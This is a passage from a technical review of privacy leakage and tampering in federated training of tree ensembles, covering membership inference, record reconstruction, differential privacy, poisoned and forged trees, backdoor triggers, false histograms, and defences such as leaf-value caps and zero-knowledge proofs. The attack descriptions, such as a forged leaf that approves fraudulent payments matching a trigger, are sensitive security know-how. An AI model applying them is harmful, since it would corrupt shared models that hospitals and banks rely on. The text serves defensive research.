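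LiRA did no better than random guessing against the private forests. Accuracy dropped at privacy budgets (ε) below 0.01 but came close to that of the non-private forests at ε = 1. On these results, differential privacy seems able to protect shared forests with little loss of accuracy.

However, LiRA also failed against the non-private forests on three of the four datasets, so only the fourth, on student dropout, could show whether the noise helped. Two of the non-private forests had also learned very little. They were right about 76% of the time on Adult and 78% on the credit card data, about the same as always predicting the more common outcome. A model whose predictions don't depend on its training data can't leak that data, and adding noise doesn't make it less accurate. Allana and colleagues did not test reconstruction.

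### How much the attacks count against differential privacy

A reconstruction can succeed even when the differential privacy guarantee holds. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record affects the result, but a useful model must still reveal patterns in the population. If a private forest shows that most older patients with high blood pressure had strokes, a neighbour can guess that E had one too, and could make the same guess even if E had never visited the hospital.

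Random guessing is too weak a baseline to distinguish knowledge about a population from knowledge about particular people. Suppose 10 of 100 people have a certain attribute, and it is the only attribute in the records. Random guessing would assign it to about 50 people, so even the best pairing of guessed and real records would leave about 40 wrong values. An attacker who knows only that 10% of the population has the attribute would assign it to 10 people. The best pairing would then leave no errors, even though the attacker knows nothing about any particular person.

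Part of the improvement over guessing that Gorgé and colleagues found may therefore come from population patterns. They compared their results only with random guesses and with DRAFT on the same forests without noise. A stricter test would also compare the reconstructed records with 100 other people from the same population. If the reconstructions were closer to the training records than to these other people's records, the difference would measure what the forest revealed about the people it was trained on.

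Gorgé and colleagues also say that differential privacy gives no direct theoretical protection against reconstruction of a dataset. This is largely true for a whole dataset, because the limit for 100 people together is a factor of e^(100ε), which is more than 20,000 even at ε = 0.1. But the guarantee does protect single values. Suppose an attacker knows everything about a patient except whether they smoke, and considers both answers equally likely. Changing the answer amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the odds can change by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The attacker's confidence can reach 55% at ε = 0.1 and 88% at ε = 1, but more than 99.9% at ε = 5. The strong results at ε = 5 are therefore well within what the guarantee allows.

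The claim that useful forests always leak also depends on dataset size. Gorgé and colleagues used 100 records because more did not improve their forests' predictions and a small dataset kept the running time manageable. But once noise is added, more records do improve predictions. With 30,000 patients, a leaf of a depth-5 tree contains about 940 on average, so noise with a scale of 100 does much less damage. Maddock and colleagues reached their AUC of 0.860 on Adult at ε = 0.1 with about 23,000 training records. At the same ε, the attack on 100 records did worse than guessing.

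For large hospitals, a small privacy budget gives a meaningful guarantee and seems to leave the model useful, though no one in these studies tried to reconstruct records from a noisy model trained on that many people. A rare-disease clinic with 100 patients is in the situation Gorgé and colleagues tested, where a budget small enough to stop the attack usually left a forest that was no longer worth sharing.

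## Sharing smaller trees and less information

A clinic with too few patients for differential privacy can still train smaller trees, or delete numbers that aren't needed for prediction before sharing the trees. Neither step comes with a formal privacy guarantee, so the clinic has to judge both by what an attacker could still infer.

### Limits on leaves, depth and number of trees

In the tree for the eight patients, F is alone in a leaf. If the hospital requires at least three patients in every leaf, the four older patients stay together, because any split would leave fewer than three on one side. Their leaf then contains three patients who had a stroke and one who did not, so F no longer stands out. A neighbour who knows that E was in the data can be only 75% sure, rather than certain, that E had a stroke. But the tree now wrongly predicts a stroke for F.

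The minimum leaf size does not protect the younger patients. Nobody in their leaf had a stroke, so anyone who knows that A was in the data still learns A's outcome. The same would be true of a leaf with 400 patients and no strokes.

A depth limit caps the number of tests on each path. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so 300 patients would average about 38 per leaf, compared with about one at depth 8. But these are averages, and F was alone at a depth of just 2. In their study of single trees, Ferry and colleagues required each leaf to hold at least 1% to 5% of the records. Even when trees could reach a depth of 10, which allows 1,023 tests, the largest had only slightly more than 60.

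Long branches expose people most, because each test on a new feature narrows the possible values further. Ferry and colleagues found that some people were more exposed than others in all their experiments. In one experiment with rule lists, which apply tests in a fixed order, the model removed less than 5% of the uncertainty about the least exposed people in the Adult dataset and more than 40% of the uncertainty about the most exposed.

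Ferry and colleagues also compared greedy trees with optimal ones, which an algorithm finds by searching for the most accurate tree within the size limits. At the same accuracy, the optimal trees always revealed less, because greedy training adds tests that contribute little. The search takes so much computation that they had to use a 10% sample of the Adult dataset to complete it.

Each of these limits applies only within a single tree. F might share a leaf with 19 other patients in one tree and with 19 different patients in another, and be the only person in both leaves. A hospital that sends 100 trees with a minimum of 20 patients per leaf may therefore still expose individuals to an attack like DRAFT, which matches people across trees.

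### Coarser bins

If the only permitted thresholds for age are 50, 60 and 70, no number of trees can narrow a patient's age to a range of less than ten years. Fixing round thresholds in advance also keeps them from revealing anything about the data. But training may then miss the best split. If the eight patients' tree could test age only at 50 or 70, its best gain from age would be 0.97 instead of 1.08.

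Coarse bins also help when clients send histograms. With 300 patients and 256 bins per feature, a bin holds about one patient on average, and when it holds exactly one, its gradient sum reveals that patient's outcome. With 16 bins, the average is about 19 patients. But clients send a new histogram for every node, and in a node with 20 patients, each of the 16 bins again holds about one. Coarse bins therefore work best with a minimum leaf size.

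Ong, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Histogram-Based Gradient Boosted Trees for Federated Learning*, proposed a system called PAX that gives each client its own number of bins in order to limit leakage. For client k, that number is:

bins_k = B · n / n_k

B is a setting common to all clients, n is the total number of records, and n_k is the number the client holds. The formula gives small clients more bins, although they need fewer. In the most uneven test, three clients held 2,721, 265 and 13 flight records. With B at 255, the largest client would get 281 bins and the smallest almost 59,000, enough to put each of its 13 records in a separate bin. The model was 91% accurate in this test, but Ong and colleagues did not try to attack it.

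### Which settings make membership inference easier

Preen and Smith measured how such settings affect membership inference. For each combination of settings, they trained ten models on different random samples of a dataset and attacked each one with LiRA. They then ranked the combinations by the attack's average AUC and repeated this for all six datasets.

The rankings were similar across datasets. The average Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64 for single trees, 0.72 for random forests and 0.67 for XGBoost. At these values, if one combination is riskier than another on one dataset, it is also riskier on a second dataset about five times out of six.

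Preen and Smith then used the results from one dataset, on 1,776 intensive-care patients, to derive simple rules for spotting the riskiest fifth of combinations. These are the main ones, expressed in the values they tested:

| Model | Settings that the rules mark as high risk |
|---|---|
| Single tree | Depth of 10 or more with a leaf minimum of 5 or less, in nearly all cases |
| Random forest | Depth of 5 or more with at least 50 trees, if each split considers a random subset of the features |
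| XGBoost | Depth of 5 or more with at least 15 trees and a minimum child weight of 1 or 2 |

XGBoost's minimum child weight is a lower limit on the Hessian sum in a node. If predictions start at 0.5, a minimum weight of 1 requires at least four patients per leaf in the first tree. Later trees need more patients per leaf, so at a predicted risk of 5%, for example, a leaf needs 22 patients to reach a weight of 1.

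The rule for random forests applies regardless of the minimum leaf size, which Preen and Smith varied from 1 to 20. This fits the concern that many trees together can single out a person even if each tree puts that person in a leaf with others. The default settings of scikit-learn's random forest and XGBoost fall into the high-risk group.

On the other five datasets, the rules classified 89% to 97% of combinations correctly. Calling every combination low risk would be right 80% of the time, so the results for high-risk combinations are more informative. The rules caught 78% to 98% of them, and 68% to 92% of the combinations the rules flagged were high risk.

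"High risk" is also relative. On a mammography dataset, the attack's AUC was only about 0.52 against even the riskiest single trees, while it was close to 1 against some forests trained on the intensive-care patients. A hospital can use the rules to avoid bad settings, but not to determine whether the remaining ones are safe for its own patients.

Avoiding the risky settings reduced accuracy only slightly. For random forests on the "sick" thyroid-disease dataset, excluding them lowered the best model's AUC by 0.005 and the attack's highest AUC by 0.13. For single trees, the most accurate settings were already outside the high-risk group on five of the six datasets, and on the sixth the loss was 0.0011. Preen and Smith conclude that accuracy does not correlate with risk, but their XGBoost results show a weak correlation of 0.30 between the model's AUC on new records and the attack's AUC. The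 gap between accuracy on training records and on new ones was a much better indicator of risk, with a correlation of 0.80.

### Checking a finished tree

Settings only limit what a tree may look like, so Preen and Smith also tested three checks on finished models. They adapted them from rules that statistics offices apply to tables and regressions before publication:

- The number of training records should exceed the number of fitted values in the model by at least ten.
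- At least k records should share each output, where k is a minimum group size.
- The model should not predict a probability at or near zero for any class.

The eight patients' tree fails all three. It has too few records, F has a leaf to itself, and every leaf contains only one class.

When a model failed all three checks, LiRA had some success against it 93% to 99% of the time, depending on how Preen and Smith measured success. But only about half of the models on which LiRA had some success failed all three checks. Many of these successes could also have been due to chance. When Preen and Smith counted only statistically significant results at low false positive rates, there was no difference between models that failed and models that passed.

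Still, the checks take little computing, whereas LiRA needed 100 extra models for each attack. A hospital could run them before sending each tree and retrain any tree that fails, although passing would not show that a tree is safe to share.

### Removing the counts

Many attacks start from the number of records in a leaf, which predictions often do not need. To hide this number, a client has to delete different fields depending on its software. According to the documentation for Treelite, a library that stores models from several tree programs in a common format, LightGBM supplies the number of records for every node, while XGBoost supplies the Hessian sum, which Treelite uses as a stand-in. An XGBoost client has to delete the Hessian sums and also each node's gain and value, because an attacker could use these to recalculate the sums.

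In a random forest, a client can go further and keep only each leaf's majority label. For the eight patients, the three leaves would be labelled "no stroke", "no stroke" and "stroke". Someone who knows that there were eight patients could no longer tell that F was alone in a leaf, because there are 21 ways to divide the number of patients among the three leaves.

This protection can fail completely when trees are deep. In the earlier example, an attacker recovered 13 of the 16 values from two trees trained on four records. The second tree has four leaves, so an attacker who knows there were four records can conclude that each leaf contains exactly one, and the labels then give the class of every record. The first tree's labels then fit only one arrangement, and the attacker recovers the same 13 values as with the counts.

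Ferry and colleagues suggest that, for larger forests, DRAFT could replace the exact counts with the weaker condition that every leaf contains at least one record of the predicted class. Nobody seems to have tested this version. The attack by Gorgé and colleagues also works without the true counts, but it uses noisy ones.

An attacker who knows the training algorithm may also learn about the training data from the tree's splits, by ruling out any dataset on which greedy training would have chosen a different test. Ferry and colleagues propose using this method in future attacks, and it would work without any counts.

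Removing the counts makes predictions less informative. A leaf where 51 of 100 patients had a stroke and one where all 100 did would both predict "stroke", so a single tree could no longer estimate a patient's risk. A forest could still report the share of trees that predict a stroke, but a leaf based on two patients would count as much as one based on 200. The hospital can still run Preen and Smith's checks because it has the training records, but auditing is harder for the server and the other hospitals, which can't see how many patients support a prediction.

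Sharing class proportions instead of counts preserves the risk estimates but loses much of the protection gained by withholding the counts, because a precise proportion narrows down what they could be. Unless a leaf has at least several hundred patients, a proportion of 0.6842 can only mean 13 patients out of 19, or a multiple of both numbers. Rounding the proportion to 0.7 would hide the counts far better.

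Hiding the shares does not stop membership inference either. Preen and Smith point to attacks that need only the predicted label. The attacker changes a record slightly and checks whether the label changes, since models tend to give more stable labels to records they were trained on.

### Sending only splits and leaf values

Boosted trees cannot replace their leaf values with labels, because each prediction is a sum of those values. Di Gennaro and colleagues therefore propose hiding only the gradient and Hessian sums. In their design, FedTree's server would still choose each split from the clients' histograms, but it would send back only the split or, for a leaf, its value. This is enough for clients to update their patients' predictions and continue training. FederBoost already works in much the same way. However, hiding the sums means clients can no longer see why the server chose a split.

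Di Gennaro and colleagues believe that this would remove the leak that TimberStrike exploits, but they have not tested it. Some arithmetic suggests that it would remove only part of it. With a base score of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.3 and λ = 1, a leaf in the first tree with N patients, N₁ of them labelled 1, has this value:

v = −0.3 · (2N − 4N₁) / (N + 4)

In their example, few combinations fit the leaf for patients under 60, because its value of −0.3818 gives N = 7 + 5.5N₁ and N must be a whole number. The other two leaves are similarly restricted:

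| Leaf value | Smallest candidate | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3818 | 7 patients, 0 labelled 1 | 18 patients, 2 labelled 1 | 29 patients, 4 labelled 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 patients, 4 labelled 1 | 8 patients, 7 labelled 1 | 12 patients, 10 labelled 1 |
| −0.15 | 4 patients, 1 labelled 1 | 12 patients, 4 labelled 1 | 20 patients, 7 labelled 1 |

If the attacker knows that there were 15 patients in total, only the first column fits, and the attack can continue as if the server had sent the sums. If the attacker knows only that there were at most 30, eight combinations remain. The proposal protects larger groups better. With 1,000 patients and the same three values, 1,364 combinations would fit even if the attacker knew the total.

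A client could shorten the list using its own records, which are part of the joint data. If one of its patients under 60 had a stroke, the first leaf cannot be the one with seven patients and no strokes. The minimum child weight, which clients know from the training settings, rules out leaves that are too small. Later trees sort the same patients again, so a solver could reject combinations that do not fit those trees, but it would have to search far more possibilities than TimberStrike does now.

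The base score also affects how much a leaf's value reveals. With a base score of 0.3 instead of 0.5, a leaf with seven patients and no strokes has a value that no other leaf with fewer than 254 patients shares. If the dataset is smaller than that, an attacker who sees the value knows the exact count.

Even without the count, the attacker learns that fewer than 19% of the patients in the first leaf had a stroke, since this is true of every candidate for that leaf. But any useful model has to reveal roughly that much, because it is what the leaf predicts.

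Rounding the leaf values would strengthen the proposal. If the server sent −0.4 instead of −0.3818, the number of combinations with up to 30 patients that fit that leaf would rise from three to more than 40. The predictions would be less precise, but if the server rounded during training, later trees could correct some of the error.

None of this protects clients from the server, which still receives every client's histograms. Clients could add secure aggregation so that the server sees only the totals. They could not combine the proposal with NVFlare's encrypted mode, because that mode shows every client the totals.

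## Malicious clients and tampered trees

Encryption, noise and smaller trees limit what others can learn from a client, but they do not stop a client from submitting harmful trees. Tree concatenation adds each client's trees to the joint model unchanged. A malicious client can poison its trees by training them on false records, or forge them by inserting arbitrary splits and leaf values. The damage depends on how the ensemble combines its trees.

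### One vote or one large number

If a malicious client supplies one of the 100 trees in a random forest that decides by majority vote, that tree can change the result only when the other 99 are almost evenly split. A client that supplies more trees does more harm. If it supplies 100 of 300 trees and they all vote "no stroke", the forest predicts "stroke" only when more than 150 of the 200 honest trees vote for it. Some forests average class shares instead of counting votes, so the server must also check that every share lies between 0 and 1.

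Boosted trees have no such limit, because the model adds up their leaf values. If 99 trees each contribute −0.3 for a patient, the score is −29.7 and the predicted risk is practically zero. A single forged leaf with a value of 50 raises the score to 20.3 and the risk to almost 100%. A much smaller value is usually enough. If a patient has a predicted risk of 5%, which corresponds to a score of about −3, a leaf value of 6 raises the risk to 95%.

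A forged tree can also affect only chosen inputs. For example, it might test for a card payment of exactly 137.42 at a petrol station, and store −50 in the leaf for such payments and 0 in every other leaf. The joint fraud model would then approve these payments and otherwise behave normally. Such a hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is called the trigger. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tool that can plant a backdoor in a forest by editing the saved trees. Flower's Bagging server would add such a tree to the joint model because it appends every tree it receives.

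### How later trees respond

Boosting can repair some of the damage, because each new tree corrects the errors of the ensemble so far. Suppose an honest hospital has 400 patients over 60, of whom 300 had a stroke, and a malicious client's tree has given them all a score of 2, which means a risk of 88%. The correct risk is 75%, a score of 1.1. When the hospital trains the next tree, G ≈ 52 and H ≈ 42 for these patients. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.3, the tree lowers their score by 0.36, about 40% of the excess. Later trees remove more, but they use splits for these repairs that could have captured new patterns.

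A leaf value of 50 can prevent honest clients' later trees from correcting the affected patients' scores. It pushes each patient's predicted risk, p, so close to 1 that the Hessian, p(1 − p), is nearly zero. The sum of their Hessians then falls below XGBoost's minimum child weight, so the honest trees cannot separate these patients from the others. A bad tree in the last round also goes uncorrected because no honest tree follows it.

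### False histograms

In histogram aggregation, a client cannot insert a tree, but it can send false sums. In the earlier example with two hospitals, the best split was at age 60. Suppose hospital 2 now claims that its two patients in their fifties, C and D, had strokes. Its G for that bin changes from 1 to −1, which changes the gains:

| Threshold | Gain with honest sums | Gain with the false sum |
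|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 70 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Both hospitals now split at 50, and the joint tree raises the predicted risk for everyone aged 50 or over. If hospital 2 changes its blood pressure histogram to match, the server cannot detect the lie, because two real stroke patients would produce the same numbers.

A larger false value does more damage but is easier to catch. If hospital 2 reports a G of −100 instead of −1 for patients aged 70 and over, the tree gives that group a leaf value of 20. But in the first tree, every g is 0.5 or −0.5 and every h is 0.25, so the absolute value of an honest G is at most twice H. Each patient also appears in exactly one bin per feature, so the bins of every feature must add up to the same totals.

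### Experiments with poisoned clients

A search up to December 2026 found only three experiments on malicious clients in federated forests or boosted trees. All three used false training data, and none tested forged trees or false histograms.

Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, had 50 clients train on images of handwritten digits for ten rounds, using Flower's bagging method. A quarter of the clients were malicious. In one attack, they changed labels to the next digit, so that a 3 became a 4. In the other, they trained on artificial digits with wrong labels. These are the accuracies of the joint models:

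| Attack | Rounds attacked | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.7% | 85.3% |
| Changed labels | All ten | 72.4% | 79.8% |
| Changed labels | Three in the middle | 70.1% | 84.4% |
| Changed labels | Last three | 65.7% | 74.0% |
| Artificial digits | All ten | 55.1% | 83.3% |
| Artificial digits | Three in the middle | 58.3% | 71.1% |
| Artificial digits | Last three | 61.1% | 62.5% |

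Attacks harmed XGBoost most when they came in the last rounds, as one would expect if later trees from honest clients repair earlier damage. Oddly, attacking in all ten rounds did less harm than attacking in only the last three. This may be partly due to chance, since Mapakshi and colleagues do not report repeated runs. In the test with artificial digits, each client also had real images of only seven of the ten digits, so some of the drop in performance in that test may come from the uneven data.

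The random forest results provide little evidence about majority voting, because the model was really XGBoost with one boosting round. Mapakshi and colleagues also left both tree models out of their tests of tampered models, reasoning that trees have no learned weights, but a client can alter a leaf value as easily as a network weight.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024) varied both the share of malicious clients and the share of labels those clients changed from 10% to 100%. They published the attack results only as graphs, but they gave figures for accuracy without an attack. Spreading the same images over 100 clients instead of ten lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 91.7% to 81.2%. This 10.5-point drop is almost as large as the one that changed labels caused in the last three rounds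 of the other study.

The third experiment did use a voting forest. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, had three clients train 100 trees each to detect attacks on computer networks, and one client reversed some of its labels:

| Labels reversed | Joint forest | Malicious client's own trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
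| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The joint forest barely changed because the 200 honest trees agreed on almost every record. The last figure for the malicious client is puzzling. Reversing 60% of yes-or-no labels is the same as reversing all of them and then restoring 40%, so the client's trees should have been wrong about as often as they were right when 40% of labels were reversed. Their accuracy should therefore have been about 2%, and the reported figure suggests that the actual attack was milder than described. The result also comes from a single run.

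Changing labels at random is a weak attack. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) developed Timber, which retrains parts of a tree to estimate how much damage each altered record would do. They presented it as the first poisoning attack on decision trees that uses knowledge of the model. Nobody seems to have tried it in federated training.

### Backdoors

None of the three experiments tested a backdoor, but centrally trained trees are easy to backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) found that in most tests, XGBoost gave the attacker's chosen answer for every record with the trigger, even though only a very small share of the training data was false. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) extended such attacks to triggers that include categorical features, with a success rate of nearly 100% in most cases across four types of model, including XGBoost.

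These results probably also apply to histogram aggregation, where the joint trees nearly match those trained on pooled records. A client whose false records make up 1% of the total should have about as much influence as someone who falsifies 1% of a central table. However, a client would have to design its trigger from its own records, while the attacker in *CatBack* could see all the training data.

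Most earlier research on federated backdoors concerned models made by averaging clients' neural networks. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), it was not enough for a client to train a backdoored network and submit it. Averaging dilutes one client's update, so attackers multiplied theirs to compensate. A boosted ensemble adds each tree's output in full, so it does not dilute a malicious client's tree in this way.

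### What a malicious server could change

A malicious server has more options than a malicious client. Under concatenation, it can drop a hospital's trees, edit their leaf values, add trees of its own or send different models to different hospitals. Each hospital can check that its own trees came back unaltered, and the hospitals can compare fingerprints of the joint model to check that they all received the same one. In a federated random forest, a missing tree does not prove tampering, because the server picks trees at random.

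FedTree's clients cannot check whether a split is good because they never see the histograms used to choose it. NVFlare's clients choose the splits themselves, but the server can give them false totals.

A dishonest server could also choose splits to learn about individual patients. FederBoost's coordinating client sees only totals, but it could ignore the gains and choose splits that leave a single patient in a node. The next totals for that node would describe only that patient, despite secure aggregation. The search found no experiments on malicious servers in federated tree training.

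### Limits on each client

The simplest defence against forged leaves is for the server to cap the size of leaf values. With a base score of 0.5, λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.3, honest leaves in the first tree stay between −0.6 and 0.6, so 0.6 would be a reasonable limit there. But ten forged trees at this limit can still total 6, enough to raise a predicted risk from 5% to 95%. The server therefore also has to limit the total that each client can contribute.

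The weights given to hospitals also need limits. Cotorobai and colleagues' server does not test the trees it draws, and if the weights follow the reported numbers of records, a hospital can get more of its trees into the forest by overstating how many records it has. For example, if three hospitals have 500, 300 and 200 records and the smallest claims 1,800, it would supply 69 of the 100 trees, enough to win every vote on its own.

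When trees vote with equal weight, a large enough majority can guarantee the result despite some malicious clients. If 70 of 100 hospitals' trees predict a stroke and 30 do not, 19 malicious hospitals among the 70 could at most change the vote to 51 against 49, leaving the prediction unchanged. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to groups of clients. Each group trains its own model, and the models vote. On handwritten digits, with 1,000 clients in 500 groups, this guaranteed at least 81% accuracy whatever 100 malicious clients did. The tests used neural networks, but the argument holds for any model, including a boosted ensemble for each group. The drawback is that each model learns from fewer records.

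### Testing trees before accepting them

A server that has its own test records can check each client's trees before adding them. Muallem and colleagues suggest comparing the clients' accuracies on a shared test set, which would have exposed their malicious client once it had reversed 40% of its labels. When the client had reversed only 20%, its accuracy was just 0.14 percentage points lower than without an attack, a drop that is easy to miss. A boosted tree is useful only in combination with the trees before it, so the server has to compare the ensemble with and without the new tree.

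Mapakshi and colleagues trained a detector to spot malicious clients by their precision, recall and loss. They report that it was 97% accurate and raised XGBoost's accuracy from 74.0% to 77.6% when an attack changed labels in the last three rounds. But in the test with attacks in all rounds, six of the eight models had recall with the detector that was 98.0% of their recall without an attack. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce the same ratio for so many models, so these figures are weak evidence that the detector works.

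Accuracy tests tend to miss backdoors because a backdoor affects only inputs that carry its trigger. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) planted one in a centrally trained random forest. The forest was still 99.0% accurate on one dataset and 99.7% on another, but it let through all the attack traffic that carried the trigger. If one patient in 10,000 matches a trigger, a test set of 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of containing no such patient.

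Because trees are readable, the server can also look for leaves that no test record reaches. Bachl and colleagues removed the least-used leaves first. On one dataset, this eliminated the backdoor, and the forest stayed more than 99% accurate even without 90% of its leaves. On the other, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time because some normal traffic resembled the trigger. In medicine, this method could do harm by removing a leaf that describes one hospital's patients with a rare disease, since that leaf looks just as unused as a backdoor.

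### Proving that a tree came from training

A client can also prove that it trained its trees correctly. *ZKBoost* does this with a zero-knowledge proof, an exchange that convinces a verifier of a statement without revealing anything else. The client first commits to its records and trees, which means that it fixes them in a sealed form it cannot change later. The proof then establishes that:

1. Every label is 0 or 1, and the base score matches the share of positive labels.
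2. Each record reaches the leaf that the client says it reaches in every tree.
3. The gradient and Hessian histograms follow from these leaves and the scores from earlier trees.
4. Every leaf value fits its sums, and every split has the highest gain available.

A forged leaf value of 50 would fail the last check, as would a path that no training record justifies. These are the costs of proving 100 trees of depth 5 on a single processor thread:

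| Dataset | Records | Time on a fast network | Time on a slower network | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 19 min | 32 min | 52 GB |
| Credit default | 30,001 | 22 min | 38 min | 61 GB |
| Forest cover | 50,000 | 53 min | 93 min | 154 GB |

The number of records has little effect on the time, which helps large hospitals. But proving a model trained on only 569 patients requires exchanging 52 GB, and the client has to repeat the exchange for every verifier. The method covers only yes-or-no outcomes and requires a special version of XGBoost, whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the standard version's.

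The proof applies to one owner's complete ensemble, so it would suit FedXGBllr, where each client trains all its trees alone. In Flower's Bagging, a client's gradients also depend on other clients' trees, so the proof would need an extension that covers those trees.

A proof of correct training does not show that the records are true, so a client can invent patients, commit to them, train on them and still produce a valid proof. *ZKBoost* suggests adding proofs about the data, for example that the records come from an approved source. The commitment does stop a client from changing its labels during training. This matters because changing labels only in the last rounds was the most harmful label attack on XGBoost in the 50-client experiment.

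### Checking what the server cannot see

Under concatenation, clients reveal their trees to the server, so it can inspect each one. Secure aggregation hides each hospital's histogram, even if it is false. The server can still check that the total G in each bin of the first tree is within the limit of twice H. If a bin exceeds that limit, the server knows that at least one hospital sent false values, but not which. In a bin with 400 patients, the limit on G is 200, so a hospital can often falsify its values considerably without being detected.

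Differential privacy also makes false reports harder to detect. With Laplace noise at a scale of 16, as in the strongest setting tested on FedTree, an honest hospital's sum is off by more than 30 about 15% of the time, so a deliberate error of that size would not stand out.

Zero-knowledge proofs could ease this conflict, because they let the server check a message it cannot read. A hospital would commit to its records once and then prove in every round that its masked histogram comes from them. *ZKBoost* already proves that histograms match committed records, but nobody appears to have combined such a proof with secure aggregation for trees. The overhead of producing a proof for every set of histograms is also unknown.
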